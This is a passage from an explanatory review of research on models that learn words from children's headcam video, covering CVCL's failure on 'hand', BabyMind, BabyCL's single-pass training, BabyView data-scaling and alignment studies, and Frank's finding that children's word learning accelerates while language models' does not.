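Most children learn "hand" early, but CVCL failed to learn it. Adults in the recordings mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand. According to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, most of the training images for the word came from the beach. CVCL therefore placed "hand" close to pictures of sand, along with the word "sand". The retrained version's accuracy on "hand" was 23%, slightly worse than guessing.

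When two words occur with the same scenes, the model can achieve a low loss by placing both words near those scenes. The negative evidence probably made "hand" even harder to learn, because the child's hands must often have been in view while adults were talking about something else, and those frames counted as evidence against "hand" referring to hands.

A child has other ways to avoid this confusion. Vong pointed out in Portside's *AI Learning Through a Baby's Eyes* that babies have hands of their own and a lot of experience with them. Mutual exclusivity would also help, since a learner that already knew "sand" as the name for sand would have a reason to look for another meaning for "hand". CVCL doesn't assume mutual exclusivity.

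*Objects Before Words* tested a different bias, towards objects. Its model, BabyMind, keeps CVCL's training task and adds a second one. For the second task, a separate tool outlines possible objects in several frames around an utterance, and the program links outlines that seem to belong to the same object. The model matches the utterance to this set of candidates rather than to a whole frame. This helps when the object is small, or comes into view a second after somebody names it.

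BabyMind raised the average on the 15 categories from 70.2% to 72.8%. "Basket" went from 29% to 42% and "foot" from 26% to 39%, but "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. When the researchers removed the matching of utterances to objects, the average dropped back to 70.3%, which suggests that the matching produced the gain. The improvement on the Konkle photographs was about one point. Each model was trained only once, and a difference of 2.6 points over 1,500 trials could be partly luck. The outlining tool also came from outside the child's experience, so BabyMind does not show that a learner could acquire the bias from the video.

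"Hand" improved only to 31%. Knowing where the objects are doesn't help much when the adults talk about hands at the beach, because sand is also there every time.

### Does a start on word learning need strong biases?

Vong and colleagues conclude that mutual exclusivity, social cues and similar aids are "not essential for making genuine progress on word learning" from one child's experience. The controls support this conclusion for words like "car", "crib" and "stairs". Jessica Sullivan, who helped make SAYCam but did not work on CVCL, said in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* that she had thought word learning was impossible without specific mental machinery, and that the study changed her mind.

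The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than some have drawn from it. The Portside article presents the findings as a challenge to Noam Chomsky and others who hold that general learning processes can't account for language, but Chomsky's argument is mainly about grammar, which a model that averages its words doesn't learn. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, told Scientific American that the study covers nouns for physical objects, while children also start learning verbs, sentence structure and abstract concepts early.

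Verbs would be hard for CVCL because it learns from still frames. Even video might not be enough for some verbs. Vong told Science News that the recordings of running show just a lot of shaking, because the child wearing the camera is the one running. The transcripts leave out intonation and emphasis, which might have drawn attention to the important word, but they also separate words clearly, which helps the model.

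A more serious qualification is that the child helped shape the data. In TIME's *AI Learns to Speak Like a Baby*, Andrei Barbu of MIT described the model as "harvesting what that child knows". Barbu argued that a robot carrying the same model around for 61 hours would not collect comparable data, because the parents were reacting to a child who was interacting with the world. Vong and colleagues accept that the child's actions, attention and social engagement supported CVCL's success. We therefore can't tell from the study how well learning by association would work on footage that a child hadn't shaped.

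Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist at the Australian National University, called the results "existence proofs" in Science News, meaning that they show one possible way for children to learn words. He suggested checking whether the model makes the same errors as children, such as calling every man "Daddy". The limited evidence available suggests that CVCL differs from children. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, acknowledged to Scientific American that the words that are easy for CVCL are not the ones children learn fastest. CVCL also trained on the same pairs many times, and *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* cites an argument by Bowers (2025) that this repetition alone invalidates any conclusion about human cognition.

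## Do the word-learning results hold for other children, a single pass and more data?

To extend the experiment to children A and Y, Vong and Lake transcribed the whole SAYCam corpus with an automatic tool based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They removed phrases that Whisper had wrongly inserted and repeated, which left 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as CVCL was trained on. Whisper was poor at telling speakers apart, so they kept all the speech, including the child's.

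### All three SAYCam children

Vong and Lake began with the same videos of child S that CVCL used. With automatic transcripts, their model scored 56.9% on Labeled-S, compared with 61.6% for CVCL. Transcription errors may not explain the whole drop, because Vong and Lake also used a different type of vision network and gave the model some information about word position.

CVCL's training and test frames came from the same videos, so near-identical frames could have inflated its score. Vong and Lake therefore trained a model only on child S's videos that supplied no test frames. It scored 57.1%, so it can't simply have memorised which words went with particular moments. The test frames still came from the same house, though, and the vision network had probably been pretrained on the test videos, without words.

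Training on both sets of videos gave the model about 3.5 times as much data as the original CVCL but raised the score only slightly, to 63.2%. Vong and Lake suggest that the extra videos mostly show more of the same scenes, or that some test categories are too ambiguous for any model; even CLIP did only slightly better.

To compare the children, the researchers built a new test for each child from that child's own videos, using the same 41 categories, such as "banana", "knee" and "porch". The models scored 51% for child S, 49% for child Y and 43% for child A, all well above guessing. Child S's score may be slightly too high because his training and test videos partly overlapped, unlike the other two children's.

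CVCL's success was therefore not limited to child S. After watching some of child A's videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the model trained on them did worse because both parents were often discussing something the camera didn't show. They did not measure how often this happened. Changing the language network affected the results less than changing the child did. A small transformer, which takes the surrounding words into account, was no better overall than averaging the words.

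### A single pass through the recordings

All these models trained on their data many times in random order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) that the training environments and learning resources of networks and humans are "poorly matched", so the networks' successes don't justify conclusions about what is innate in children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* addresses one part of this mismatch, which is that CVCL's training cycled through shuffled data up to 400 times, while a child lives through each day once, in order.

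Shuffling and repeating the training data helps a network in two ways. First, it mixes different scenes in each batch. Consecutive headcam frames are nearly identical, so a batch taken from one morning in the kitchen contains few differences for contrastive learning to use. Second, it reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains only on the latest material tends to lose what it learned earlier.

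The paper's own model, BabyCL, goes through child S's 221 hours once, in chronological order, and stores part of the material in two memories. One holds stretches of video about three minutes long, formed by grouping similar frames, and the other holds frames paired with utterances. Each memory has a short-term part with the latest 10% of the stream and a long-term part with a random selection of past material amounting to another 50%.

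BabyCL does eight extra rounds of training on a mixture of new and stored material whenever new stretches arrive. It learns vision and words together from scratch. It trains on CVCL's task of matching frames to utterances and on two visual tasks. The first is recognising altered copies of the same frame, and the second is predicting which stretch a frame came from, much like Orhan's temporal classification.

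| Training on child S's recordings | Labeled-S |
|---|---|
| CVCL, shuffled data, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| CVCL, one pass in order | 27.5% |
| CVCL, one pass in order, with as many training steps as BabyCL | 36.4% |
| BabyCL | 43.4% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Bowers's objection has some force, because CVCL's own method learned almost nothing from one pass. Replaying stored material helped, and BabyCL's other changes added 7 points with the same number of training steps. BabyCL's advantage over guessing was a little over half that of the repeatedly trained model, although the matched training schedule revisited each item only about six times. On a separate two-choice test of matching frames to phrases such as "wash cup" or "fill cup", BabyCL scored 61.0%, close to the repeatedly trained model's 63.1%.

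A model can therefore learn some word–referent mappings without hundreds of passes through the data. But BabyCL's memory is unlike a child's, because it stores 60% of the stream, about 130 hours of video, as exact frames that the model can retrieve at any time. When the researchers cut the visual memory to 12% of the stream, the score in their best runs fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only one point above CVCL with replay.

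BabyCL also doesn't address the rest of Bowers's case. He points out that children turn degraded input into well-structured languages, that networks learn impossible languages about as easily as they learn possible ones, and that only humans show a critical period for language learning. These arguments are mostly about language as a system, so a model that matches nouns to pictures can't settle them.

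### More video and better vision

CVCL has to learn both to represent images and to match words to them. Frank and colleagues separated these two tasks using BabyView. They trained models on 2,441 hours of mostly English recordings from 48 children, about forty times CVCL's 61 hours.

Their model keeps CVCL's basic design but divides each frame into 16 regions and matches the utterance to the best one. The researchers then varied only the vision network. Some versions had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others from BabyView's 9.7 million frames. Both kinds learned with DINOv3, a later version of DINO, without labels or captions.

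With the largest internet-trained vision network, the model scored 81.6% on 60 words from the Konkle test. Versions with vision networks trained on headcam video scored above chance once they had enough data. However, they scored far lower than the internet-trained version at every amount of data, at about the level Vong and Lake had found. The speech in these homes therefore contains enough information to learn what most of the tested nouns refer to, if the learner's vision is already well trained.

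Frank and colleagues built a second test of 82 categories from frames in BabyView's non-English videos, to check whether internet-trained vision had done better only because the Konkle photographs resemble internet images. These videos were not used for word learning, but the child-trained vision networks had already trained on them. The internet-trained networks still did clearly better.

Better vision greatly improved word learning, which changes how one should read CVCL's poor score on the Konkle test. The linear probe and the work of Ke and colleagues had suggested that better vision alone would not help much. Frank and colleagues also found that even child-trained networks could sort the Konkle photographs almost perfectly when given an average embedding for each category. The likely explanation is that separating a clean photograph of a spoon from one of a button is fairly easy, but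 learning the word requires the model to detect what is common to many cluttered frames in which the spoon is small, blurred or half hidden.

Pooling children mattered much less. When Frank and colleagues held the number of frame–utterance pairs constant, models trained on recordings from one child or a few did about as well as models trained on recordings from many. They tested this only with the strongest vision network and up to 300,000 pairs. Still, the result suggests that the main drawback of one child's recordings is that there are too few, at least for learning common nouns.

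### How often adults talk about what the child can see

Even a learner with excellent vision learns nothing useful about the word "cow" when a parent describes a future trip to see cows. Frank and colleagues measured this problem by using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to rate the referential alignment of every pair from 0 to 100. With a cut-off of 50, 10% of the pairs counted as aligned. In 7% the speaker named the object, and most of the other aligned pairs contained remarks like "look at that!" People checked a sample of 1,500 pairs, and their judgments suggest that the true figure for aligned pairs is nearer 16%.

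The researchers' best model scored 88.8% when trained on only the aligned pairs, about 172,000, which was 7 points better than when trained on the full set of 1.7 million. Removing the aligned pairs from the full set sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of unaligned pairs, matched for sentence length and how often they contained common nouns, improved it slightly.

Most speech therefore seems to make it harder for this kind of model to learn to name objects. But models trained on all the speech had word embeddings that agreed better with people's judgments of which nouns are related. Embeddings from a model that learned only from which words occur together, without pictures, agreed even better.

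A child can't filter speech as Gemini did, because that requires already knowing what the words mean. The 88.8% is better understood as an estimate of how much a learner would gain from knowing which utterances to attend to. Gaze, pointing and tone of voice could all help a child pick out those utterances. This gives social cues a fairly specific role in word learning, although none of these models learned to use them.

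Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, had reached a similar estimate by another method. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the frames recorded during it. In 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children, an average of 12.6% of utterances were highly aligned. People were better at matching utterances to frames when CLIP's score was high, which supports the measure. The score can still be wrong. For example, CLIP gave a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in view.

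Some families in that study were close to 16% and others were close to 8%. This twofold difference makes Vong and Lake's explanation for child A more plausible, although it comes from other children. Tan and colleagues and Frank and colleagues both based their estimates on BabyView, so the agreement between them is a check on the methods but weak evidence about families elsewhere.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) compared headcam video with more orderly kinds of data. They calculated how similar each picture was to its own words, then shuffled the words among the pictures and calculated the similarities again. Their alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarities, which is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if the sets don't overlap. They then trained the same contrastive design on similar amounts of each kind of data and tested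 it on words and simple grammar, with two choices per question.

| Training data | Alignment score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView: children's headcam video | 0.012 | 53.6% |
| Ego4D: adults' headcam video | 0.017 | 50.8% |
| HowTo100M: instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% |
| COCO-MC: photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% |
| Guessing | – | 50% |

A second kind of model, which learned by writing captions, scored 50.5% after training on BabyView. These results are not directly comparable with the much better ones of Frank and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues' test included rare words, adjectives and grammar, while the Konkle test used 60 common nouns. Lin and colleagues also used only the 863 hours in an earlier release of BabyView and did not allow vision models trained on internet data.

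They conclude that alignment drives the differences, and support this by deliberately mismatching captions and photographs. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 48.8% when they shuffled all the captions, but only to 61.2% when they shuffled three-quarters of them, still well above the accuracy of any model trained on headcam video. BabyView's speech is somewhat less aligned than that, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a contrastive model can tolerate a lot of irrelevant speech if the pictures are clear. This fits Frank and colleagues' finding that much of the difficulty is visual.

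### Children speed up and the models do not

Frank and colleagues also compared how quickly their models and children improve. They converted the training data into time by assuming 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour, so the whole set equals about seven months. They estimated the children's scores from Wordbank, an archive of parents' reports on which words their children know, by assuming that a child would choose the right picture for a known word and guess for the others.

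The models began to learn from little data and then improved gradually. Children knew few of the test words at their first birthday, despite having had more hours of experience than the models, but learned the words very quickly during their second year. The comparison is rough because the models saw each pair up to 20 times in random order, so their curves show the effect of more data and don't simulate growing up. But children also improved much faster than the models on a harder vocabulary test for ages 5 to 12, on which the best model scored only 48%.

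Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, put a number on this kind of speeding up. He used repeated vocabulary reports for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the probability that child i says word j at age t is

P = exp(θ_i(t) − δ_j) / (1 + exp(θ_i(t) − δ_j))

where δ_j is the difficulty of the word and θ_i(t) is the child's ability:

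θ_i(t) = ξ_i + κ_i log(t / a₀) + log H

Here ξ_i is the child's basic learning efficiency, a₀ is a reference age, and H is a constant for waking hours. The exponent κ_i describes acceleration. All hours of experience count equally if κ_i is 1, and later hours count for more if it is above 1.

The average exponent κ was between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five datasets. Under this model, the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to t^κ. A child's age increases by a fifth between 20 and 24 months, so the odds would also rise by a fifth if the exponent were 1. With Frank's estimates, they rise about seven- to elevenfold. This matches the everyday observation that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

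For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly their predictions of each word improved with more training. The exponents of this improvement clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across models trained on increasing amounts of text.

Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory and processing improve, and because the language they already know helps them work out new words. The order of the input is unlikely to explain the speedup, since ordering text by age or simplicity has not helped language models.

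The contrast is large, but the two exponents don't measure quite the same thing. The children's figures come from parents' reports of words their children said, so some of the acceleration may reflect clearer or more frequent speech. The language models made predictions from text and had no visual input, so their exponent can't be applied directly to CVCL. The children's exponent also depends on counting experience from birth. If useful word learning began at 8 months, the same growth at 20 months would correspond to an exponent of about 6 to 8, still far above 1.

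Frank also had to estimate how much speech the children heard, because the vocabulary reports came without recordings of their homes. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset with both recordings and vocabulary reports. The project recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days, and caregivers reported the children's vocabulary every month from the age of 8 months. The total of 1.18 million hours counts simultaneous recordings from several cameras and microphones separately, and includes 2,000 to 6,000 hours of transcribed speech for each child.

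Researchers could use these data to check whether a child's learning speeds up relative to the speech in that child's home. Raviv and colleagues have found that each household has a stable vocabulary, which occasional recordings, such as SAYCam's roughly two sessions a week, consistently miss. However, the new recordings can't simply replace headcam video, because the cameras are fixed in the rooms and don't show what was in front of the child when somebody said a word.
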